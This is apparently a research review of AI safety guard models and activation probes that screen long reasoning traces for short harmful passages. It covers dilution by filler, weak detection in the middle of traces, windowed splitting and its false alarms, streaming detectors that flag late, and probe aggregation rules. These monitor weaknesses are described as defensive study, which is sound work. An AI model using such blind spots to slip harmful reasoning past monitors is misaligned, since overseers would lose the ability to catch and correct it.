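But the evidence for this is thin. The same team built the guard and the test, and they report neither the harmful share nor any other guard's scores on the long documents. The insertions may have been easy to spot. Recall also dropped to 78% when AprielGuard wrote out its reasoning before the verdict, which means it missed roughly 31 of about 141 harmful documents instead of 6. The written reasoning may have left out the harmful sentence.

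A second test by Kasundra and colleagues used simulated records of AI agents at work, up to 32,000 tokens long, with harmful content in places such as prompts, reasoning traces and tool calls. Llama Guard 3 detected 23% of the unsafe records, gpt-oss-safeguard 46% and AprielGuard 77%, compared with 68%, 86% and 89% on ordinary safety benchmarks. The records differ from those benchmarks in much more than length, so dilution can't explain the whole drop. Still, gpt-oss-safeguard's weak result is a reason not to rely too heavily on its strong result with Wikipedia filler.

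### How far padded text resembles a real trace

A harmful passage placed in Wikipedia filler is surrounded by unrelated text. In a real trace, the surrounding sentences usually concern the same request as the passage, and include restatements of the request, reasoning about it and perhaps objections to it. This could make the harm easier to detect, because the surrounding text also contains signs of it, or harder, because the passage no longer stands out.

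In *LongGuard*, filler on a similar topic gave higher recall than random filler at every length, but only by 2 to 4 points on average. *LongGuard* suggests that related text keeps the guard sensitive to risk. It reports the effect only for harmful samples, so related filler could also make guards more likely to flag any text. The effect is small compared with a loss of 50 points.

Recall also fell with other kinds of filler. With real chatbot conversations, the average recall of six guards fell from 68.7% to 27.3% as length increased from 256 to 32,768 words. With computer code it fell from 83.7% to 49.0%, and with Chinese Wikipedia from 71.7% to 38.7%. These figures are based on only 50 harmful samples per length, but recall fell with all three fillers.

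The researchers also padded real reasoning traces from Li and colleagues' test set. They left out the "potentially harmful" traces and added Wikipedia text to the rest, bringing each to roughly 1,000 to 16,000 words. Six guards averaged an F1 of 53.6%, barely above the 50% they would have scored by flagging everything. YuFeng-XGuard and the strict version of Qwen3Guard each scored about 84%, while NemotronGuard V3 scored 12%.

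Those two good scores do not show that a guard can find a short harmful passage in a long trace. The whole trace served as the harmful sample, and at an average of about 810 words it made up about 13% of a padded text of average length. A two-sentence passage in a trace of several thousand words would make up 1% or less. The padding was also encyclopedia text, whereas in practice a harmful passage is surrounded by the rest of the trace.

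Labelled collections of harmful traces have the opposite limitation. The dataset of Kakkar and colleagues has a higher share of harmful sentences than any Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested, and that share falls in the range where *LongGuard* found that guards performed best.

Harm is naturally sparse in the Qwen3 traces that Gao and colleagues studied, but they measured what models write, not how well guard models detect it. *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought* (2025), a dataset of traces in which Gemini 2.0 Flash gave each sentence up to three labels, is another possible source of sparse harm. Kakkar and colleagues describe it as mostly well-behaved responses with little harmful behaviour, which makes it less suitable for studying how harm unfolds but useful for studying dilution. People would need to check the labels first, since Gemini could have missed brief harm and labelled it harmless.

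Evidence from ordinary responses and web pages helps only a little. *Kelp* (2025), which presents a guard that runs while a model writes, reports that only 1.25% of harmful responses had their first harmful word within the first ten tokens. Harmful responses therefore usually begin with some harmless text, but this figure doesn't show how much of each response is harmful. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) introduces labelled web pages of different lengths, which could be used to test detection in naturally long text, but web pages differ from a model's reasoning about a request. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) notes that short harmful responses are rare in most test sets, so overall F1 can hide a guard's failure to catch them.

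A direct test would use natural traces in which people have marked a short harmful passage. Each guard would judge the full trace and then a version with some of the harmless sentences removed. If recall is higher on the shortened version, the trace's own harmless reasoning lowers detection much as Wikipedia text does. If recall is the same or lower, the losses measured with filler overstate the problem for real traces. Lower recall would also mean that the surrounding reasoning helps the guard.

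## Where in the trace the passage sits

A detector may catch a harmful passage in one part of a trace and miss the same passage in another. Researchers first measured such position effects by asking models to look up facts in long texts. The effect on simple lookups has almost disappeared since 2023, but many guard models still show a large position effect.

### From "Lost in the Middle" to current models

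Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, and varied the position of the only passage that contained the answer. Accuracy was highest when that passage was at the very start or end and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could fall by more than 20%. At its worst, the model scored below the 56.1% it achieved from memory, with no passages at all.

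This shape did not always appear in later tests. In *HELMET* (2024), with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, models generally did best on text near the end, and often did better on the middle than on the start. In *MGAL* (2026), models did worst in the middle on tasks about words and paragraphs, but most did best there when filling in a missing sentence.

A passage's position has little or no effect on how well newer models do simple lookups. McKinnon (2025), in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, scattered 20 invented snippets of dialogue through transcripts of the television series *Friends* and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash 26 questions about them. The model answered all 26 correctly at every length tested, up to about 647,000 words.

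*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026, not the ReasoningShield team) repeated Liu and colleagues' 2023 test with 20 documents and 500 questions per language. In English, GPT-5.2's scores at its best and worst positions differed by 2.1 points, compared with 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. The best of five scores will nearly always be slightly higher than the worst, so 2.1 points is close to no effect. Models that reasoned before answering varied even less across positions. However, the 19 documents without the answer were random, whereas the 2023 test used passages closely related to the question, which probably made it harder.

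The surrounding text can bring back the effect of position. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) placed a school maths problem at the end or in the middle of a long text of other maths problems. The table shows how often four recent models solved it in texts of about 8,000 tokens.

| Model | Among solved problems, end / middle | Among unanswered problems, end / middle |
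|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 98% / 98% | 100% / 64% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% / 98% | 100% / 68% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 96% / 98% | 98% / 78% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 98% / 90% | 100% / 44% |

Each score is based on only 50 problems, but the drops in the last column are too large to be chance. Position may not be the only cause, though, because Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model surrounded by unanswered questions may answer the wrong one. In the five older models they tested, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to another problem in the text, compared with 22% for problems at the end. When unrelated news and encyclopedia text of the same length replaced the other problems, position made almost no difference to those models.

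Recent models seldom miss a fact because of its position alone, but position can matter when nearby text could be mistaken for the target. A reasoning trace is closer to the second case because most of its sentences concern the same request.

### Looking up a fact and noticing harm

A lookup question specifies what to find. For example, McKinnon's question "What is Monica's favorite ice cream flavor?" shares several words with the snippet that answers it. A safety judge is given only a general description of harm, and the text may not contain any. A perfect lookup score is therefore weak evidence that a model would detect a harmful passage in the same place.

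Finding errors is a closer comparison. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), models searched financial documents for errors and did best on those near the end, less well on those near the beginning, and worst on those in the middle. Even GPT-5 found only half of the errors in the English documents.

In a small example from *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a model reviewing chemistry results noticed three of five planted errors at first and all five by the second turn of the conversation. It had also accepted the error-free version at first, but its verdict became indeterminate in that second turn. Prompting a model to look again may therefore raise false alarms as well as recall.

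Position doesn't always affect safety behaviour. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested whether models refuse when they have to infer a harmful goal from fragments in a long text. At 16,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b was about equally safe wherever the fragments were, although it became less safe as texts grew longer. Refusing a request is a different task from flagging a passage, but the result shows that long texts can cause safety failures even when a model does no worse with fragments in the middle.

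### Guard models at five positions

*LongGuard* measures position effects in guard models directly. Its harmful samples have 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the filler before them, so 0% is the start of the text and 100% is the end. The study summarises the results as the difference in recall between the ends and the middle:

gap = average recall at 0% and 100% − average recall at 25%, 50% and 75%

| Harmful text | Gap, 256 words | Gap, 16,384 words |
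|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 6.7 points | 30.9 points |
| Responses | 0.1 points | 17.9 points |

The position of a harmful passage hardly matters in a 256-word text, partly because a typical passage fills much of the text. A test on short texts would therefore miss the problem that position causes in long traces.

On prompts, guards did well when the harmful passage was at the start or the end. On responses, they did best at the start at every length, but only about as well at the very end as in the middle. The gap between the ends and the middle understates the start's advantage on responses because it averages the start with the end. If recall at the end was the same as in the middle, a gap of 17.9 points means that recall at the start was about 36 points higher than in the middle.

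At 32,768 words, the gap averaged over prompts and responses shrank from 24.4 to 17.1 points, but recall for prompts at the very end dropped from 55.5% to 31.3%, so the smaller gap was not an improvement. The longest texts may have exceeded some guards' input limits, which would affect the end first if the excess was cut off there.

The guards differed widely in how much their recall varied with the passage's position at 8,192 and 16,384 words. *LongGuard* classes gpt-oss-safeguard-20B and PolyGuard-7B as robust. NemotronReasoning-4B had the largest gap in recall between positions (44.1 points), followed by GuardReasoner-8B (38.0) and YuFeng-XGuard-8B (37.6). WildGuard and ShieldGemma had almost no gap, but only because they missed nearly everything at every position.

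The comparison is weakened because the scores for different positions seem to come from different samples. The benchmark has about 15,200 samples and 30,400 padded texts, or one text per sample for each of the two kinds of Wikipedia filler, so each sample seems to appear at only one position. If the harmful responses were divided evenly, there would be about 70 samples per position at each length. Some positions could have received easier samples by chance, which might account for a few points but is unlikely to explain gaps that grow steadily with length to 18 and 31 points.

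### Harmful sentences in a list

Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested how the position of harmful sentences in a numbered list affects their detection. They fixed the length at 1,500 tokens and the harmful share at 25%, then put the harmful sentences in the first, middle or last third of the list, or spread them throughout. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 detected more of the harmful sentences when they were in the first third than in the middle, and the fewest when they were in the last. Spreading the sentences out gave results close to the average for the three positions.

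Mistral was the exception, doing slightly better in the middle than at the beginning on the toxic and offensive language datasets. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest this may come from sliding-window attention, in which each token draws directly on only a limited stretch of earlier text. They did not test this explanation, and it is doubtful here because a 1,500-token list fits well inside the 4,096-token window of the original Mistral 7B.

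These lists are a poor match for a trace with two harmful sentences. A quarter of each list is harmful, so putting all the harmful sentences in one third of it makes that third about 75% harmful. Still, as in *LongGuard*'s results on responses, harmful sentences at the end have no detection advantage. A team that assumed a U-shaped curve would expect good detection in the last part of a trace and might not get it.

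### Proposed causes

*LongGuard* attributes the difference between prompts and responses to chat templates, the fixed text and markers that surround each turn of a conversation. Its plausible but untested explanation is that a guard relies on both ends of the user's turn to locate the instruction in a prompt, but mainly on the opening of a response, where signs of refusal or agreement tend to appear.

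The position of the user's question could also explain the results for responses. The guard's input puts the question just before the response, so a harmful answer at the start sits next to the request it answers. Repeating the question after the response would help to test this. In a similar test, Liu and colleagues put the question both before and after the text. This made models almost perfect at looking up values in lists of random codes but barely changed the pattern with Wikipedia passages.

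The explanation that models are trained on short text has more experimental support. Liu and colleagues found that encoder-decoder models, which process the whole input before they start writing, performed fairly evenly across positions on inputs no longer than those in their training. On longer inputs, the U-shaped curve appeared. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked the model Hunyuan-A13B during further training on long texts. In inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model had been worst at facts 30% to 80% of the way through, and this weakness shrank as training continued. Both tests involved looking up facts, so they don't show whether the same training would help a guard notice harm.

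A third explanation is that the design of language models favours the first tokens. Each token can draw on the tokens before it but not those after it, so information from the start of a text has many routes to the output. The last tokens have the most direct route. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) found an uneven U-shaped pattern of influence in GPT-2 and Qwen2 models before any training, so training data can't be its only cause. The pattern was still there after pretraining. Influence isn't the same as accuracy, though, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's perfect lookups suggest that a model can learn to find facts in the middle even if its design favours the ends.

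In one version of this explanation, the first tokens draw attention away from the harmful passage. *LongGuard* found that as texts grew longer, attention to the template, which includes the first token, fell slightly in most guards, while attention to the filler rose. The attention that the harmful passage lost therefore went to the filler, not the template. However, *LongGuard* compared texts of different lengths here, so this result doesn't explain why one position is better than another.

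### Traces that begin cautiously

Suppose a model spends the first 1,000 words of a 4,000-word trace restating the request and listing legal risks, then works out usable instructions, and finally decides to refuse. The harmful passage is in the middle, where guards did badly at detecting harmful text in both prompts and responses. If the trace ended with the instructions instead of a refusal, the results on responses suggest that detection would be no better.

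A guard that relies heavily on the opening would also give the most weight to the part of the trace that looks safest. It might do much better on traces where the harm begins in the first few sentences, as in some HarmThoughts examples. A benchmark with many such traces could therefore overstate how well the guard detects harm that appears later.

Position may also matter when a guard checks a trace as the model writes it. If the guard rereads the whole trace each time, the newest sentences are always at the end, which was not a favourable position for detecting harmful passages in responses.

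These predictions come from padded texts and still need testing on natural traces. A cautious opening pushes the harmful passage further back and may also make the whole trace seem responsible. To separate the two effects, a researcher could replace the opening with neutral text of the same length. If recall stays the same, the cautious wording made no difference, and any drop in recall compared with the same passage at the start would be due to position.

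### Designing a position test

A sound test puts the same passage at several positions in a text of fixed length. *LongGuard* calculates the amount of filler before the passage as

words before = (total words − words in the passage) × position

A 100-word passage in a 4,096-word text would have 0, 999, 1,998, 2,997 or 3,996 words before it at the five positions. The filler should be the same each time, because otherwise a difference in recall could come from the filler. In the test by Liu and colleagues, only the order of the passages changed.

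Using the same passages at every position also makes small tests more informative. Suppose a guard catches 45 of 60 passages at the start and 36 of 60 in the middle. If these were two different sets of passages, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. If they were the same 60, the researcher could compare the two verdicts on each passage. The guard might have caught ten passages only at the start and one only in the middle, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

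The test also needs harmless passages at the same positions. Otherwise, a guard that flags more passages near the start, harmful or not, would seem better at detecting harm there.

Researchers should report recall, false alarms and unreadable outputs for each position. Zhang and colleagues recommend including at least one position away from the ends, since testing only the start and end would miss weaker performance in the middle. They reviewed 11 popular long-context benchmarks and found none that controlled position, filler and length together for reasoning tasks.

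Moving a passage within a real trace can make the text incoherent, because instructions may refer to a plan a few sentences earlier. One way to avoid this is to take a trace with plenty of harmless reasoning on both sides of the harmful passage and cut three excerpts of equal length from it. One excerpt would begin shortly before the passage, another would have it in the middle, and the third would end shortly after it. The sentences next to the passage would stay the same in all three.

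## Splitting the trace into pieces and combining the verdicts

A harmful passage that makes up 0.3% of a long trace can make up most of a short excerpt from it. A guard can therefore regain some of its recall by judging the trace in pieces. *LongGuard* tests the simplest way to do this, which needs no retraining:

1. Cut the text into consecutive windows of W words. A text of L words gives N = L / W windows, rounded up.
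2. Give each window to the guard separately.
3. Flag the whole text if the guard flags any window.

A 100-word passage that falls inside a 256-word window makes up 39% of the guard's input, however long the trace is. Each window is also about as short as the texts on which guards perform well.

Because the cuts fall at fixed places, they can divide a passage. A 40-word passage that is equally likely to start anywhere fits inside a single 64-word window 39% of the time, a 128-word window 70% of the time and a 256-word window 85% of the time. When a single cut divides the passage, one window still contains at least half of it, but half of an instruction may not look harmful.

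### The price in false alarms

Every extra window is another chance to flag harmless text. Suppose a guard wrongly flags each harmless window with probability f, and its mistakes are independent. It passes one window with probability 1 − f and all N windows with probability (1 − f)^N, so

probability of a false alarm on the trace = 1 − (1 − f)^N

If the guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows (f = 1%), it would falsely flag 15% of harmless traces with 16 windows and 99% of those with 512. To falsely flag only 5% of harmless traces with 512 windows, it would need an f of 0.01%, or one mistake in 10,000 windows.

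*LongGuard* reports the average false-alarm rate of six guards with 64-word windows. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those figures.

| Text length | Windows | False alarms, measured | False alarms, assuming a constant rate | Rate per window added since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 4 | 21.8% | 21.8% | – |
| 1,024 words | 16 | 30.8% | 23.9% | 1.0% |
| 4,096 words | 64 | 44.3% | 31.8% | 0.45% |
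| 16,384 words | 256 | 64.2% | 56.0% | 0.23% |
| 32,768 words | 512 | 75.5% | 75.5% | 0.15% |

The share of harmless texts that passed fell from 78.2% for the shortest texts to 24.5% for the longest. Spread over the 508 added windows, this drop corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 0.23% per window. But assuming this constant rate underestimates the false alarms at every length in between, by more than 12 percentage points at 4,096 words. Extrapolating from the first row alone would be much less accurate, because it implies a rate of 6% per window, which would make a false alarm almost certain by 64 windows.

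The formula fits badly because the windows differ. The shortest texts consist largely of the safe samples, and some of those come from XSTest and OR-Bench, which test whether models overreact to harmless requests. Most windows in longer texts contain only pre-screened Wikipedia filler.

Averaging over guards also makes the false-alarm rate per window appear to fall. Suppose one guard wrongly flags 1% of windows and another 0.05%. The first soon flags nearly every text, and after that almost all new false alarms come from the second. Their combined rate would appear to drop from 0.46% per window over the first 64 windows to 0.15% over the next 448, although each guard's own rate stayed the same. False alarms probably cluster too, since a text with one suspicious-looking window is likely to have others.

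The figure of roughly 0.2% therefore describes screened encyclopedia text, and assuming the same rate for reasoning traces would be risky. The harmless windows of a trace about a dangerous request may look more like the safe samples than like the filler. If a guard falsely flagged 1% of harmless windows, it would falsely flag 47% of harmless 4,096-word traces.

The number of windows affects the false-alarm rate more than their size does. With 64 windows, the rate was 44.3% for 64-word windows, 39.1% for 256-word windows and 34.9% for 512-word windows, even though the 512-word windows covered eight times as much text as the 64-word ones.

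### How much detection improves

The next table shows the six guards' average results on texts of 32,768 words. Recall for the split texts is a rough estimate based on the average F1 and false-alarm rate.

| Window size | F1 | False alarms | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 40.2% | 16% | 29% |
| 512 words | 77.5% | 35% | 79% |
| 256 words | 78.1% | 45% | 85% |
| 128 words | 77.4% | 58% | 90% |
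| 64 words | 76.1% | 75% | 95% |

Splitting nearly doubles F1 and greatly increases recall, but F1 makes the overall result look better than it is. About 58% of the texts are harmful, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 73%, five points below the best window size. F1 is also a poor guide to window size, because it barely changes between windows of 512 and 64 words while the false-alarm rate more than doubles.

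On 256-word texts, splitting slightly lowered F1, from 82.7% to between 81.5% and 81.9%. The researchers therefore built a lookup table, which they call context-aware hyperparameter routing. For each of eight lengths, and separately for prompts and responses, the table lists the setting with the highest F1 on part of the benchmark. One option is to leave the text whole. The guard first judges the whole text, and a verdict of "unsafe" is final. Otherwise, the program looks up the setting for that length and runs the guard again with it.

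On the held-out part of the benchmark, routing raised F1, averaged over all lengths, from 64.9% to 82.0%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from 16.9% to 29.4%. Most of the benefit comes from splitting itself. Over five tests, the average score was 61.8% without splitting, 82.2% with splitting at a single fixed setting, and 83.6% with full routing. The table would need refitting for ordinary traffic, because choosing settings by F1 on mostly harmful texts favours settings that flag a lot.

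### Sharpening selected attention heads

A milder remedy leaves the text whole and changes how the guard reads it. *LongGuard* makes the attention heads that best pick out harmful text more selective by dividing their scores by a number τ between 0 and 1:

weight of a token = e^(its score / τ) / (sum of e^(score / τ) over all tokens)

In the earlier example of 100 harmful tokens among 32,000 tokens of filler, each harmful token scored 2 points higher than each filler token, and together they received about 2% of the weight. Setting τ to 0.5 doubles the advantage to 4 points and raises their share to about 15%. The method doesn't require knowing where the harmful passage is, because it magnifies differences already in the scores.

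At 32,768 words, the best fixed setting raised F1 from 40.2% to 56.2%, far less than splitting did. But with routing, the method raised the false-alarm rate on the held-out texts only to 21.9%, and it uses fewer tokens. It needs access to the guard's internal attention, so it works only with open-weight guards.

### Guards that gained almost nothing

The averages conceal large differences between guards. This table shows F1 on the padded ReasoningShield traces, using routing for both remedies.

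| Guard model | Unchanged | Splitting | Sharpened heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemotronGuard V3 | 11.6% | 76.4% | 51.9% |
| NemotronGuard V2 | 19.6% | 69.5% | 62.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 44.9% | 67.2% | 53.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 78.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 83.6% | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 83.7% | 83.6% | 84.3% |

Splitting raised the average by 22 points, but the whole gain came from the three weakest guards. Even with splitting, none of them matched the two best guards' scores on unsplit text, so switching to one of those two would have helped more than splitting.

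The pattern was similar across all five tests. PolyGuard lost 0.1 points on average and Qwen3Guard gained 1.8, while both Nemotron guards gained about 40. YuFeng-XGuard gained 22.7, mostly on one set of long attack prompts where 88% of its original outputs had been unreadable. Splitting fixed the format of its verdicts on those prompts, which is useful but doesn't show that its judgement improved.

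The padded traces contain long harmful samples, so these results don't show what would happen with a two-sentence harmful passage. On the main benchmark, where the samples are shorter, splitting did help YuFeng-XGuard (from 75.9% to 84.4%) and Qwen3Guard (from 80.3% to 85.2%).

### What a window leaves out

A guard that judges each window separately cannot use one window to interpret another. Suppose a cut falls after the third sentence of the invented trace about a fake doctor's note. The next window opens with "Adding a real doctor's name would make it look genuine", and nothing in that window explains what "it" is. Including the user's question in every window would help. *LongGuard* describes splitting the whole input, which for a response includes the question, so later windows may lack the question.

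Harm can also build up over a much longer stretch. The traces Kakkar and colleagues collected from OpenThinker-7B average 80 sentences. At 20 words a sentence, such a trace would fill 25 windows of 64 words, with about three sentences in each. One window might contain the plan, another a list of materials and a third a check of the details. Each could look ordinary to a guard that checks every window separately.

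Most of *LongGuard*'s tests can't reveal this loss, because they place one short, self-contained sample in unrelated text. The padded traces are a partial exception, since many of the original traces are longer than a window. PolyGuard's 2.2-point drop on these traces might come from missing context, but might equally come from extra false alarms.

Missing context can also make harmless text look harmful. A sentence that describes a dangerous act may be safe only because the next one condemns it. When the researchers split each 256-word text into four pieces, the false-alarm rate rose from 14.2% to 21.8%, although the guards judged the same words. Some of that rise comes from giving each text four chances to trigger a false alarm instead of one, and missing context may account for some of the rest.

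### Overlapping windows, summaries and stricter rules

Overlapping windows solve the problem of divided passages when the passages are short enough. If 128-word windows start every 64 words, for example, any passage of up to 65 words lies entirely inside at least one window. A 32,768-word trace then needs 511 windows instead of 256. False alarms should rise by less than the formula implies, because neighbouring windows share half their text and the guard will often make the same mistake on both. *LongGuard* tests only windows that don't overlap, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

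Overlapping windows don't help with harm spread across a whole trace. For that, a program could add a short summary of the earlier text to each window. The summary would clarify what words like "it" refer to without adding much filler, but it could also omit the one detail that makes a later sentence harmful, or repeat the model's justifications for helping. No study has directly tested this design on harmful traces.

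The closest evidence comes from *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which adds a verifier to a small guard that judges each word as a model writes it. When the guard flags something, the verifier predicts a summary of what is likely to come next, rather than summarising what came before. It then reasons about the text as a whole and gives its own verdict. The system stops the response only if both verdicts are "unsafe". On four sets of sensitive but harmless requests, the share of responses wrongly blocked fell from 28.7% to 7.2%. The verifier adds both context and a second verdict, and the result doesn't show which matters more. The test also used answers rather than reasoning traces.

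A stricter rule can reduce false alarms without added context, for example by flagging a trace only when the guard flags at least two windows. With 512 independent windows and a false-alarm rate of 0.2% per window, 64% of harmless traces would have at least one flagged window, but only 27% would have two or more. But a short passage usually falls in one or two windows, so this rule would miss many of the passages that splitting is meant to find.

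Combining the two ideas might work better. With 128-word windows that start every 32 words, a 40-word passage lies entirely inside at least two neighbouring windows. A program could then require flags on two neighbouring windows without automatically excluding short passages. Whether this helps depends on how often the guard makes the same mistake on both windows, which a team could measure on its own harmless traces.

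### Judging text as the model writes it

A streaming detector gives verdicts while the model is still writing, so a program can stop the model or withhold the text. As with splitting, each additional verdict is another chance for a false alarm, and one false alarm is enough to stop a harmless response.

The Streaming Content Monitor shows how much training matters here. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025; not the team behind ReasoningShield) describe it in *From Judgment to Interference*. They built it from Qwen2.5 models and trained it on FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 responses with a label for every word. A language model first labelled each sentence. In harmful sentences, the researchers then marked nouns, verbs and other content words as harmful, but not words such as "of" and "the". This method is crude, and they acknowledge that it can miss subtler kinds of harm.

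During training, one part of the monitor scores each token and another scores the whole response. An extra term keeps the two consistent:

loss = −log(1 − r + r × t)

Here r is the predicted probability that the response is harmful, and t is the highest score of any token. The loss is large when r is high but t is low. In deployment, the monitor uses only the token scores and stops the response once k tokens have scored above a threshold.

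An ordinary Qwen2.5-7B classifier wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless responses when it judged each one once, at the end, but 37% when it judged every partial version as the text grew. The 7-billion-parameter monitor wrongly flagged about 2%. Raising k, the number of harmful tokens required to flag a response, from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 84% to 98% and lowered recall from about 99% to 91%. This is useful evidence for stricter rules, but a third of the words in FineHarm's harmful responses count as harmful, so those responses reach ten harmful tokens quickly. The same requirement could lower recall much more when the harmful passage is only two sentences long.

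Qwen3Guard-Stream, described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), learned where harm begins in a different way. Its developers cut harmful responses off at each token and had several models continue them. A token could mark the start of harm only if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a separate judge also considered the text up to that token unsafe. The judge is necessary because most models can continue a harmless opening with harmful text. In use, the detector must flag two tokens in a row, which filters out isolated mistakes.

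Qwen3Guard's streaming version scores about two points lower on average than the version that reads the finished text. The gap is smaller on thinking content, where the 8-billion-parameter streaming version has an F1 of 83.6% and the full-text version of the same size has 84.0%.

Streaming does not remove dilution, however. In *LongGuard*, Qwen3Guard-Stream's recall in strict mode fell from 84.6% at 256 words to 18.4% at 32,768. Two-thirds of the samples were prompts, which the detector judges only once, at the end, so this result only partly tests streaming. But even if all its detections at 32,768 words were responses, it caught at most 58% of the harmful responses.

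*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) checks the text after every sentence instead of every token. On its test of thinking followed by an answer, three guards built for finished text had an F1 above 91% when they judged the complete response. When they judged it again after each sentence, they wrongly flagged 45% to 59% of the safe responses at some point. Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly flagged 12.6%, and GPT-5.5 flagged 7.4%. The responses in the paper's timing test average 160 tokens, so these rates could be considerably higher on a trace of several thousand words.

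They trained their own guard, SentGuard, on partial as well as complete responses, which raised the share of unsafe responses it flagged within two sentences from 66.9% to 89.8% on the same test. The system also holds back each sentence until the guard has judged the text up to that point, so users don't see flagged sentences.

### When the harm comes late

The Streaming Content Monitor's best-known result is that it performs about as well as full-text detectors after seeing 18% of a response on average. It stops about half of harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. These figures are weak evidence of early warning, because FineHarm's harmful responses are harmful almost from the start. They average 21 sentences, of which 46% are harmful, with harmful words spread fairly evenly. If the harmful sentences fell at random, the first would typically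 appear around the second sentence, about 10% of the way through.

The same caution applies to *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026). Its five classifiers read 30% of each response and reached about 85% to 95% of their full-text score on a measure that combines precision and recall over all thresholds. The first words of an answer often show whether the model will refuse or help, but a reasoning trace more often opens by restating the request and can change direction several times.

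Some apparent early detections are predictions. For *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first harmful word in 300 responses. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor both tended to intervene before that word. Fang and colleagues, who were testing a rival method, suspect that the two detectors react to keywords. The detectors may instead correctly infer from the request what is coming. In either case, a test that uses only harmful responses counts the early flag as a success, but the same flag would be a false alarm on a trace that goes on to refuse.

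A prediction can also miss harm that appears later. *Chain of Risk* (2026) describes a case in which a model treats a request as fictional game content, reasons about it in fairly harmless terms and then gives usable harmful instructions in its answer. The early text in that case would not have justified a confident warning.

A streaming detector can still find late harm if it keeps checking until the end and reacts soon after the harm begins. Qwen3Guard-Stream's developers come closest to measuring this. In answers, the detector's first flag fell inside the first sentence that people had marked as harmful about 86% of the time. In 569 samples that included thinking, it detected the harm within 128 tokens only about 67% of the time. A two-sentence passage of 40 words is roughly 53 tokens, so a model could finish writing it well before a flag arrives. Holding back one sentence at a time would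 not be enough to hide the passage from a user.

A useful test would place the first harmful sentence early, midway and late in traces of the same length, then measure the delay from that sentence to the first flag. Earlier flags should be counted separately, and harmless traces of the same length would show how many false alarms build up as a trace goes on.

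## Reading the model's internal activations token by token

A guard model has to process a trace from scratch, whereas a probe reuses the activations that the reasoning model's layers computed for each token while writing the trace. Turning those activations into a harm score takes very little extra arithmetic, so the probe can score each token as soon as the reasoning model writes it.

### From activations to a verdict

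The simplest kind of probe works in four steps:

1. Take each token's activations at one layer, often near the middle of the model.
2. Multiply each activation by a learned weight and add up the results to get a score for the token.
3. Combine the scores of all the tokens into one number, using an aggregation rule.
4. Flag the text if that number is above a threshold.

For a token with activations x1 to xd, the score in step 2 is

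s = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 + … + wd × xd + b

Training on labelled text sets the weights w and the constant b so that harmful text scores high and harmless text scores low. Some probes use a small neural network instead of a weighted sum.

The aggregation rule largely determines how well a probe works on long text. The table lists five rules for a text of N tokens with scores s(1) to s(N).

| Aggregation rule | Score of the whole text |
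|---|---|
| Mean | (s(1) + … + s(N)) / N |
| Attention weighting | (e^a(1) × s(1) + … + e^a(N) × s(N)) / (e^a(1) + … + e^a(N)) |
| Maximum | highest s(t) |
| Moving average | highest m(t), where m(t) = α × s(t) + (1 − α) × m(t−1) |
| Maximum of rolling means | highest mean of any w consecutive scores |

In attention weighting, a(t) is a second learned score that sets how much weight a token gets. In the moving average, α is between 0 and 1, and a higher α gives recent tokens more weight.

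Suppose a harmful passage has 50 tokens that each score +4, and every harmless token scores −1. One text has 150 harmless tokens around the passage, and another has 9,950. A third text has 10,000 harmless tokens, but the probe wrongly scores one of them +5. The next table uses α = 0.5, w = 10 and an attention advantage of 2 for every high-scoring token.

| Aggregation rule | Harmful, 200 tokens | Harmful, 10,000 tokens | Harmless, one misread token |
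|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.25 | −0.98 | −1.0 |
| Attention weighting | 2.6 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Maximum | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Moving average | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 4.0 | 4.0 | −0.4 |

With a threshold of 0, the mean token score detects the harmful passage in the short text but misses it in the long one. Attention weighting gives the same results, because filler dilutes the weights as it dilutes attention inside guard models.

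Filler doesn't affect the maximum, but the maximum also flags the harmless text. Raising the threshold can't fix this, because the misread token scores higher than the harmful ones. The risk of a false flag grows with the length of the text, as it does when a guard judges a trace in windows. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold, and these errors are independent, a plain maximum falsely flags 0.2% of 200-token texts, about 10% of 10,000-token texts and nearly every text of 900,000 tokens.

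Rolling means filter out isolated errors because they average a single high-scoring token with its low-scoring neighbours. Two misread tokens within the same ten would still raise the mean to 0.2 and trigger a false alarm. A longer window would prevent that but would again partly dilute the scores of short harmful phrases. A five-token phrase scores 1.5 with a 10-token window and −0.4 with a 40-token one.

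The example assumes that harmful tokens score +4 however long the text is. In a real model, a token's activations depend on the earlier text, so a long context could also lower the token scores themselves. But this dependence also means the activations can carry information about a plan from hundreds of words earlier, which a guard that judges each window separately doesn't have.

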